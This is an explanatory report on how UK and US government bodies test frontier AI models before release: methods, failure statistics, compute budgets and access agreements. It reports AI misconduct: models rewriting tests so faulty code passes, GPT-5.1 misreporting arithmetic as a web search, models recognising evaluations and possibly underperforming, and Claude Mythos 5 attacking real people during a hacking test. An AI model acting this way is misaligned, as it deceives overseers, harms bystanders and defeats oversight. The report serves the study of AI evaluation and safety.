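# How governments test new frontier AI models before their capabilities are widely known

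## What is a government test of a frontier model, and who runs one?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time of its release. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build these models and test them before selling access. Since late 2023, some governments have also run their own tests. Their staff or outside experts try to find out what a model can do, how well its maker has protected it against misuse, and what it does when it works without supervision. A pre-deployment evaluation is a test done before the public can use the model.

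The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, officially CAISSI since September 2026) do most of this testing. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Neither body certifies models as safe. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI's account of its first year, says the science is too young to support confident assurances that a particular system is safe. A test covers only one version of a model, on the tasks that the testers had the time and access to try.

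### One model, from training to later updates

Suppose an American company is building a model that it plans to sell both as a chatbot and as an agent, which carries out long tasks with software tools. The company trains the model for weeks or months and saves intermediate versions. Its engineers run test questions on those versions, so they see the first signs of any new skill. Outsiders have very little information. To identify models that will probably match or beat the best existing ones, UK AISI has used scaling laws, the observed relation between the computing power used in training and the resulting ability. It acknowledges that this method could miss risky systems. Even a good estimate indicates only the model's general ability, not whether it can do something specific, such as break into a hospital's network.

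Next, employees use the model internally for code and experiments while the company's safety staff test it, often using a version without the usual refusals. Some models never leave this stage. A government knows only what the company chooses to show it about these models, which can be a lot. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 5, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. That total also includes tests done after release, and NIST did not say how many were done before.

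In a limited preview, the company gives trusted partners, such as security firms or power grid operators, access to the model before its general release. Knowledge of the model's abilities then starts to spread, though usually under confidentiality agreements. A voluntary US framework of June 2026 would give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners, making it the first to have access after the developer.

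Public release gives everyone access to the model at once, including outside researchers, criminals and foreign intelligence services. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download and run it, and the company cannot take it back. A government with no agreement for earlier access starts its own testing after release. For example, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, after the Chinese company Z.ai released it on June 16, 2026.

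The model keeps changing after release. The company may connect it to web search, let it take in longer documents, or let customers train it further for special purposes. Outsiders may write better agent software for it or discover a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. UK AISI treats both kinds of change as reasons to test again, since either can increase what users can do with the model.

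The developer has access to a model first and, until release, decides who else gets it. But a company that has never tried a certain kind of task on its model may know as little about the result as any government does. After release, an outsider who finds a jailbreak may know about it before the company does.

### What a test can answer

The most familiar tests measure capability. A common format in cybersecurity is the "capture the flag" challenge. Testers hide a short piece of text, called the flag, in a computer system, and the model has to break in and find it. Software can score the attempt by checking whether the model produced the flag. Testers can roughly locate the limit of the model's skill by making the system harder to break into or by requiring several steps in a row.

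Testers separately check whether a model's safeguards work. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. A tester might ask for help with one step of a specific crime and, when the model refuses, try again with a false pretext or disguised wording. The test measures how much effort it takes to get a useful answer. A model with modest abilities can fail badly without putting anyone in much danger, but a very capable one may be acceptable for public use only as long as its safeguards hold.

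Capability testers often want a different version of the model from the one customers will get, because if a model refuses to write an attack, they can't tell whether it could have written one. NIST reports that developers frequently provide CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed for this reason. To test the safeguards themselves, testers need the version the company plans to sell, including its filters.

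Other tests examine how a model behaves when it acts on its own. A tester might ask it to repair a faulty program until the program passes a set of checks, then read the log of what it did. The log might show that the model rewrote the checks so that the faulty program passed. The problem is then the model's conduct, since it has the skill to edit code and no safeguard failed, because nobody made a harmful request. Researchers call this reward hacking, and NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists it among the risks that the centre's agent security team assesses, along with the hijacking of agents by outsiders. UK AISI is concerned more broadly with whether autonomous systems can carry out long sequences of actions in ways that might limit human oversight.

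Testers cannot measure some dangerous abilities directly. No agency will ask a model to help a volunteer make a real chemical weapon, so testers use harmless tasks that require similar knowledge and must show that these are fair substitutes. They also need a baseline, such as the score of a human expert or an earlier model. Testers can also run what UK AISI calls a human uplift study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. These studies are slow and expensive, but they come closest to measuring how much a model would help someone misuse it.

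The time available limits how thoroughly a government can test a model. UK AISI has described a pilot scheme that begins with automated tests, which take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. If a result is worrying or surprising, staff spend a further one to two weeks writing better prompts and devising new attacks by hand. A large jump in capability calls for full red-teaming, in which experts deliberately try to make the model or its safeguards fail, and this can take several more weeks. The institute presented these tiers as an ideal it was working towards. Run one after another, they could easily take longer than a 30-day window. Testers who stop after the automated stage have the weakest evidence, and UK AISI warned against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

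### The main bodies

CAISI began under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute, which tested new models and worked with companies on standards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, on June 3, 2025 (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*). Lutnick complained of regulation under the guise of national security, but he kept testing among the centre's tasks, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons (Commerce Department, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). The centre also assesses foreign models and looks for hidden backdoors in them.

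The centre's latest renaming followed from a government-wide change in terminology. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records that President Trump signed an order on September 29, 2026, replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The centre's official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's careers page for the centre, last updated on September 30, already uses the new name, so the change was made by then.

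The new words cover the same field of work as the old ones. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the order's definition of Super Intelligence, which points to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Headlines on the same page still use the older abbreviation.

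CAISI cannot compel anyone; its remit is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations. Its agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. CAISI formally reports to the director of NIST, but that reporting line has become less clear. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. An Associated Press story of November 8, published by PBS News as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), said that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

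UK AISI was founded in November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 14, 2025. Its job is to give the government evidence about the most advanced AI systems, which it tests before and after release for chemical, biological and cyber misuse, weak safeguards and risks from autonomous action. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the findings go to AI companies, which use them to strengthen safeguards, and to national security partners. The institute is a research body rather than a regulator, and it tests unreleased models by arrangement with their developers. NIST lists a pre-deployment evaluation that the institute conducted jointly with its American counterpart when both still had "Safety" in their names.

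The EU AI Office, by contrast, is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, and it is mainly concerned with whether developers obey that law. The Act allows the Commission to demand documents, to evaluate a model itself in certain circumstances and require access for that purpose, and to fine companies that refuse. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, but they do not establish routine testing of every model before release.

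The newcomer is the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps to protect the government's most sensitive networks. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the agency a formal part in judging commercial AI models. Its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The NSA's role under the order is much narrower than CAISI's general remit and does not cover biology or chemistry. Developers take part by choice, and the order rules out using it as a basis for mandatory licensing or approval before release.

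### Why a government wants to know early

The most obvious reason to test a model early is that fixing software takes time. A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software can help whoever gets access to it first. Defenders have to confirm each flaw, write a patch and get thousands of organisations to install it, while an attacker needs only one organisation that hasn't. A few weeks' lead lets defenders do some of that work before the same ability is on general sale. The June order provides for a clearinghouse, run with industry, to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. To support this work, a test has to show which software needs fixing, and a high score on a set of hacking exercises does not show that.

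A warning can help even when no patch exists. A water plant operator who expects more capable attackers can disconnect equipment that does not need to be online, or monitor the network more closely. Many operators have little or no security staff. The order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that should get better access to defensive tools, including, where appropriate, the covered models themselves.

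Preparing for misuse involves more than protecting computer networks. Evidence that a model gives novices real help with biology would matter to health authorities and the police, whose plans take longer to change than software. UK AISI counts such preparedness among the main benefits of independent testing, and adds that state testers can draw on national security information when they judge a risk. A company may know its model very well but know little about the groups that would want to abuse it. Early results also help the developer, which can fix a weak safeguard before outsiders find it.

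A government may also want a company to delay a release to allow time for patches or safeguards. Under the US arrangements it can only ask, since neither CAISI nor the NSA can order a company to wait. It has to ask while the company can still delay the release, which is no longer possible once other people have downloaded an open-weight model. Delaying even a closed model helps much less if a competitor releases an equally capable one in the meantime.

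## Why does public use reveal things that testing before release missed?

Before release, government testers try a model on a limited set of tasks, often within a few weeks and on a version the developer is still changing. After release, the public makes far more attempts than testers can, and people bring their own tools, budgets and problems. OpenAI alone had more than a billion active users by the end of July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). The model also changes after testing, and some models can tell a test from ordinary use.

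### The number of attempts

Suppose that one request in 100,000 gets a model to give a dangerous answer that its safeguards should have stopped. If p is the chance of failure on one attempt, then 1 − p is the chance that the attempt passes without incident, and (1 − p)^n is the chance that n attempts in a row do. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1/100,000, it grows like this:

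| Attempts | Chance of seeing at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 20,000 | 18% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | more than 99.99% |

If a failure occurs in about one of every 100,000 attempts, a team that makes 20,000 attempts will probably not see it. A million attempts by the public will almost surely expose it, producing about ten examples on average.

Finding no failures in testing is also weaker evidence than it seems. After 20,000 attempts without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is the rate p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^20,000 = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/20,000, or 15 in 100,000, which is fifteen times the rate in the example. At that rate, a million public attempts would produce about 150 failures.

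The real gap between testing and public use is much wider than 20,000 against a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of requests and the traffic of released models at billions of requests a day.

The formula assumes that every attempt is an independent random draw from the same pool of requests the public will send. Testers often break that assumption by reusing their prompts. Suppose testers make their 20,000 attempts by sending 200 prompts 100 times each. If every prompt carries the same small risk, the repetition doesn't reduce their chance of finding the failure. But if one wording in 100,000 causes the failure every time and the rest never do, the repeats add no information. The testers have in effect made only 200 draws, and their chance of finding the failure drops from 18% to 0.2%. Jones and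 colleagues found that a few requests often account for much of the risk.

Public users can also write different kinds of prompts from testers. If nobody on the testing team writes prompts in Vietnamese, the team will miss any failure that occurs only in Vietnamese, however many attempts it makes. But skilled red-teamers do not choose prompts at random, and one who knows where safeguards tend to be weak may find in an afternoon a failure that a million casual users would miss.

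Public attempts also build on one another. People who want a forbidden answer learn from each refusal and change their approach, and when one of them succeeds, others can copy the wording. A failure that occurred once in 100,000 attempts before its discovery may then be reproducible by everyone who has read about it.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tried to forecast rare failures from small tests. They gave each request a probability of drawing out the unwanted behaviour, because a request that the model nearly always refuses may still succeed once in a thousand tries. A tester who samples one answer would probably miss this. With these probabilities, the chance of at least one failure across n requests is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). They converted each probability into a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest requests, this score rises roughly in a straight line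 with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a test set and extended it to larger numbers of requests.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using Anthropic models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer that a model that gave no harmful answers in testing may give some in wider use. But across their tests of the single riskiest request, about a third of the forecasts underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous error. The method also assumes that test requests resemble public ones and that attackers do not adapt.

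### Tools, agent software and computing budget

More attempts help only if each one gives the model a fair chance to succeed. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability, and for agents it depends heavily on the software around the model. In a typical run, the model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model responds with its next step. This repeats until the model finishes the task or reaches a limit set by the tester, usually measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

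*More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 briefing from UK AISI, examines how token limits affect a model's score. The institute's researchers ran models on hacking, programming, mathematics, academic and medical tasks, and tracked each model's success as the token budget grew rather than scoring it once. Models solved about 8% of the tasks in the institute's hacking suite only after the budget had reached 10 million tokens, and some of those tasks took up to 50 million. No model completed "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, on fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have reported that no model could complete the attack.

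The institute also measures a model's time horizon, which here means the length of hacking task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones, so the upward trend over the past year looked about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. A low token limit is therefore a serious problem for early warning, because it hides most of the difference a government wants to detect between a new model and its predecessor.

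Until recently, testers had a reasonable case for keeping budgets low. In March 2026, UK AISI explained that extra budget had rarely changed results on hacking tasks, because earlier models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. That began to change in November 2025. Working with the security company Irregular, the institute found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

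The paper behind the July briefing gives a more mixed picture than the briefing's headline. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks, with five runs per task. They used one simple agent program, which summarised the earlier part of a run when the text grew too long and let the model submit up to 999 answers. The program told the model whether each answer was right in only one of the main experiment's two versions.

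The study's token budgets were much larger than those other published tests typically allow, but they added only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points on the two programming sets. The briefing reports a gain of about 25% on similar tasks, but it measures that gain from a budget of 1 million tokens, while published programming tests already allow up to 7 or 16 million. The study's larger budgets added about 12 points on both FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, which covers specialist knowledge in many fields. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, a larger budget made almost no difference.

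So some tests remain useful even when run with little computing. UK AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. Hacking is therefore one of the subjects where a test with little computing is most likely to mislead. Real attackers also get the feedback that the paper's software supplied, because they can see whether a break-in worked.

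UK AISI has kept its 2.5-million-token limit for some purposes, although it acknowledged in May 2026 that the limit and the institute's simple agent software understate what models can do. Without the limit, the newest models solve so many of the tasks that nobody can calculate a time horizon for them. A tester with two weeks and a fixed budget may have to choose between a fixed limit, which allows a fair comparison between models, and a generous one, which comes closer to showing what a model can do.

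After release, thousands of programmers write their own agent software and connect the model to their own tools. Most of these set-ups will be no better than the official tester's, but one better set-up is enough to show that the earlier score was too low.

### Problems that no test designer had in mind

Test designers have to decide in advance what to look for and how to score it. The hacking suite in McFadyen and colleagues' study, for example, consists of 71 capture-the-flag challenges. Users bring problems that have no predetermined answer. An engineer might ask about a fault in an obscure industrial controller, and a chemist might notice that a suggested shortcut works. The designer of a general test probably doesn't know either subject well enough to write the question or judge the answer.

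Experts also correct the model as they work with it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the model got feedback on whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when it didn't. A specialist who answers "no, that can't be right" gives the model some of the same help, but less reliably, because a specialist can be wrong and the study's software always had the correct answer.

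Users differ in language as well as expertise. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* compares usage across languages that each had at least a million active users in June 2026. Testing every dangerous subject in each of those languages would take many times more work than testing in one.

Some discoveries come from ordinary requests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser tool to do arithmetic and presented this to the user as a search. The behaviour was harmless in itself, but it was a form of reward hacking, and it occurred more often than any other misconduct the company tracked across several releases. A designer could easily write a test for false claims about searching, but would first have to think that a model might make them.

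### Changes after release

A tested version can soon be out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.2 in December and GPT-5.4 in March 2026. A model can also change substantially before release. UK AISI received two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and the newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. If the institute had tested only the older version, its report would have understated the model's ability.

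UK AISI notes in its July briefing that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. An agency can't assume that a new version can do everything the old one did, or that it still has the same weaknesses.

New tools can make a model more useful without changing its parameters. *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by the British technology trade body techUK, reports that agents that can search or run code are increasingly useful for parts of biological design. If a company adds a tool six months after release, a biology test of the model without it no longer describes what customers can use.

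Falling prices have a similar effect. Suppose a successful attack on a simulated network takes 30 million tokens. A tester may decide that few criminals would pay for them, but if the price per token falls by 90%, the same attack costs a tenth as much. UK AISI expects cheaper computing to make more of these capabilities available to ordinary users. Testers can prepare for this by paying for expensive runs now, which show what cheap runs may achieve later, but they have no comparable way to prepare for tools that don't exist yet.

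### Models that recognise a test

Models may also behave differently in testing than in public use, which would add to the problems above. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) draws on the institute's testing of unreleased models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of that model considered in 96% of cases in one such test that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intended.

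Models can often recognise a test because it looks artificial. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of past work into tests and real use, the model labelled almost 100% of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real traffic. This shows that the model could tell them apart when asked, but doesn't show that it considers the question unprompted.

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and there is less evidence on that. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examined the figures Anthropic published for Mythos 5.2. In Anthropic's audit, an investigator used tools that read a model's internal state, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2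 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, against 32% to 36% for three earlier Anthropic models. But cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might take more risks because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

During a UK AISI hacking test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, through software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat bad conduct as important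 evidence even when the model's reasoning suggests it thought the situation was a simulation.

Good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognised the test. The better behaviour alone can't show which explanation is right, since either could have caused it.

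Most of this evidence concerns how models behave rather than what they can do. A model that suspected a test could in principle also perform below its real ability, and the tester could not distinguish the resulting low score from one caused by a small budget or poor agent software. Public use gives a partial check on both problems, since most real requests do not look like tests.

### How much good testers can catch

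There is a respectable case that skilled testers catch most of what matters, and that public use mainly adds detail. Claude Mythos Preview is the best example, because Anthropic discovered that it was much more capable than the company's last model without releasing it to millions of users. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for the model described a "striking leap" in test scores over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The company decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

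UK AISI's testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of requests, rose from minutes to hours as safeguards improved. A few experts can find jailbreaks because they search deliberately, so the calculation for random attempts greatly understates their chances. But finding one jailbreak does not reveal all the others, so a developer that fixes it may still be surprised by the next.

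OpenAI's work offers the strongest evidence that developers can predict how a model will behave in everyday use. The company takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last answer and has the new model write a replacement. It then counts how often the new answers contain any of 20 types of misconduct. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, and OpenAI registered its predictions for GPT-5.4 before releasing that model. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the forecast might be 15 or about 7. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the method was also right 92% of the time about whether a problem would become more or less common. OpenAI says the method would have exposed calculator hacking before release.

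GPT-5.2 also labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real traffic. Replaying conversations therefore avoids much of the problem of models recognising tests in ordinary chat, and it lets a developer examine far more situations than its staff could invent.

But OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. It would very likely miss a failure that occurs once in ten million messages, yet a service that handles a billion messages a day would produce about 100 such failures daily. The worst forecasts were also off by roughly ten times as much as the typical one. And because the method replays old conversations, it leaves out any requests people start making for things the previous model could not do. It is therefore much better at forecasting misconduct than at discovering new abilities.

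This method is also harder for governments to use because the private conversations belong to the developer. OpenAI tested how well it might work for outsiders by applying it to 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The average error was a factor of 2.44, up from 1.75 with recent company data. In a companion post, OpenAI reported that 95% of the WildChat predictions fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An agency could use the method with public data today to tell a common problem from a rare one, but could not rely on it for a precise estimate.

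The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* draws a different lesson from Mythos Preview, arguing that testing before release is necessary but that control should rest mainly on staged release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. The two positions are closer than they look, because good testers can see a large general advance, a common type of misconduct or a weak safeguard before release, but are much less likely to find a one-in-a-million failure or a use that depends on a tool someone builds later. Even when testers find a problem early, people may disagree about how serious it is, as they did over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

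### What public use reveals soonest

Public use is quickest to reveal abilities that many people want and can check for themselves. If a model becomes much better at programming, its users know within hours, because they can run the code it writes and see whether it works. Public use also quickly reveals jailbreaks that somebody posts online and odd habits that turn up in everyday conversations.

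Public use is much slower to reveal what a model can do in biology and chemistry. A person who gets dangerous help from a model needs materials, equipment and time to find out whether the advice works, and has strong reasons to keep it secret. An honest user might notice that an answer looks too helpful without being able to judge what a novice could do with it. In these fields, a government will probably learn more from a human uplift study than from months of public use.

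Political influence is hard to measure both before and after release. Anthropic classified one test of Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to run an influence campaign as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people and partly because the model's scores were already near the top of the scale. After release, a campaign can target real people, but they may not know that a model wrote what they read, and no single reader can see the whole campaign.

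Public use reveals only some of what a new model can do in hacking. Security researchers may publish the flaws they find with it, sometimes within days, while criminals and intelligence services use theirs in secret. Few ordinary users will try the longest attacks, because those cost the most to attempt. A government that waits for public evidence will hear first from the people who want the flaws fixed, and may learn what criminals and intelligence services have found only after an attack.

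## How does a government get a model before the public does?

Governments mostly get early access by asking for it. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can force a developer to hand over an unreleased model, so early testing has so far depended on voluntary agreements. These are usually memoranda of understanding, signed documents in which two parties set out how they intend to work together. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the first American ones as not legally binding. A company that stopped cooperating might face political consequences, but it would face no penalty in court.

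Companies have reasons to sign anyway, since government testers bring national security knowledge that a company lacks and share their findings privately. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits governments with deep expertise in national security fields such as cybersecurity.

### The American agreements

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI on August 29, 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, they were the first of their kind between the US government and the industry. Each set up a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after public release. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart. Anthropic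 says the work began with consultations and grew into continuing tests at various stages of a model's development.

The agreements remained in place after the administration that made them left office. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers with publicly known agreements to five. It also said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's 2025 policy programme. A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

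The stated purpose of the agreements had also shifted. In 2024, the institute wrote mainly about safety risks and ways to reduce them. By 2026, NIST also expected the agreements to help the government understand the state of international AI competition.

Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that within a week, on May 11, the Commerce Department's link to the announcement led to an error message, and later to CAISI's general website. Removing the page makes the terms harder for outsiders to check, though it does not cancel an agreement.

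Slides that NIST (2026) prepared in March give the clearest summary of those terms. Under the memoranda, CAISI gets privileged access to models before and after release. It shares its results with the company in confidence, so that the company can improve its safeguards and CAISI can improve its tests. The companies also waive their terms of service, which would normally prohibit testers from trying to jailbreak a commercial model. The slides are less clear about who had signed. They list "3 MOUs with Frontier labs, UK AISI, GSA", which could mean three agreements with AI companies or three in total.

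Under the May agreements, CAISI can also test models with reduced safeguards and work in classified environments, where it can use secret questions. A set of questions about the steps that experts consider hardest in making a weapon, for example, would help someone trying to make one.

Other agencies help CAISI write those questions. In November 2024 it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members: the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, people from more than 10 agencies were taking part. They help develop tests, run joint red-teaming exercises and assess risks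 in fields ranging from nuclear and biological security to conventional military capabilities.

The taskforce also aims to pass its findings to national security agencies for use in their own missions, according to the March slides. So a company that submits a model for a safety test should expect the results to reach agencies interested in the model's capabilities for other reasons.

### Britain's arrangements

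UK AISI also works by voluntary agreement, and ministers have been more willing to name companies than models. In January 2026 an MP noted that Google DeepMind had given the institute early access to Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, declined to give a "running commentary" on which models the institute was testing or could use, citing commercial and security sensitivities. The exchange appears in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. In another answer on the site, from March, Narayan said that the government had signed and published memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

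Narayan named the same three companies to MPs on July 8, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). The minister said that the institute had evaluated all of their recent core frontier models, and that no other country outside the United States had such access before release. In June, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Lords minister said that the institute was one of very few organisations that could use Mythos and Fable before their launch. The ministers did not name Meta in these statements, nor xAI or Microsoft, which have agreements with CAISI. In a Reuters story, Sandle lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google "and others", so the ministers' list may be incomplete.

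At the July hearing, the MP Charlie Maynard objected that the institute had no legal authority to demand models and that Britain was relying on American goodwill. Narayan, the minister, knew of no country outside the United States that got early access through a law, and replied that Britain had got its access by building an institute that companies found worth working with. By that reasoning, Parliament should legislate only if a law would work better. Narayan did not rule out a law, and called the existing access "very tenuous".

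Within two months, Anthropic reportedly withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute before launch, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. An institute's technical skill makes it useful to a company, but doesn't let it compel access when the company has other reasons to refuse.

### One test, from delivery to feedback

No agency has published a full log of a pre-deployment test, so this account is a rough one based on what is known. The company and the agency first agree on the version to test, the risks to examine, the dates and who may see the results. The company then opens an account for the testers. In most cases it keeps the model on its own servers rather than sending them a copy, and the testers send requests through a programming interface, much as a business customer would, but with different permissions.

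Government testers can get much more access than customers do. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, in 2025 Anthropic gave government researchers systems from several stages of development, non-public configurations and internal security information. The researchers also worked with early safeguards and data from classifiers, the separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. The AI Security Institute confirms that Anthropic and OpenAI both provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

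The testers next connect the model to their own agent software and start the automated tasks. Some early failures will have nothing to do with the model's ability. A tool may crash, or a filter left on by mistake may block an answer. The testers have to fix these faults and rerun the affected tasks. If the model does unexpectedly well on, say, a biology task, specialists from another agency can examine its answers and write harder questions.

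Feedback is most useful while testing is still under way. Suppose the testers find a jailbreak in the first week. They send the company the exact wording, the company retrains a classifier, and the testers attack the new version. If they can't break it with a reasonable amount of work, they have learned something about the version that will be released. If the company makes the repair the night before release, the testers know only that the old version was vulnerable. When testing ends, the agency gives the company a confidential report. The public may see a few paragraphs of it in the system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model.

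### What each kind of access can show

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) contains the most systematic comparison of the kinds of access evaluators can have to a model. It mainly covers independent evaluators, but government testers face the same technical limits. Each kind of access helps answer a different question.

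| What the tester gets | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| The ordinary interface | What can a customer make the product do with its safeguards on? |
| A version without safeguards | How much can the model do when it does not refuse? |
| The model's visible reasoning | Did it fail because it lacked the ability, or for some other reason? |
| Permission to fine-tune it | What could someone get from the model by training it further? |
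| Its weights and internal activity | Does it have abilities or behaviour that its answers never reveal? |
| The developer's internal documents | What did the company test, and do its results agree with the tester's? |

Charnock and colleagues group testers' access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, a tester can send requests and read the output. This includes versions without safeguards and, in some arrangements, the chain of thought, which is the working a model writes out before it answers. A low score on a chemistry task is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability if the chain of thought shows the model deciding not to help. Black-box results still depend on how well the testers choose their requests.

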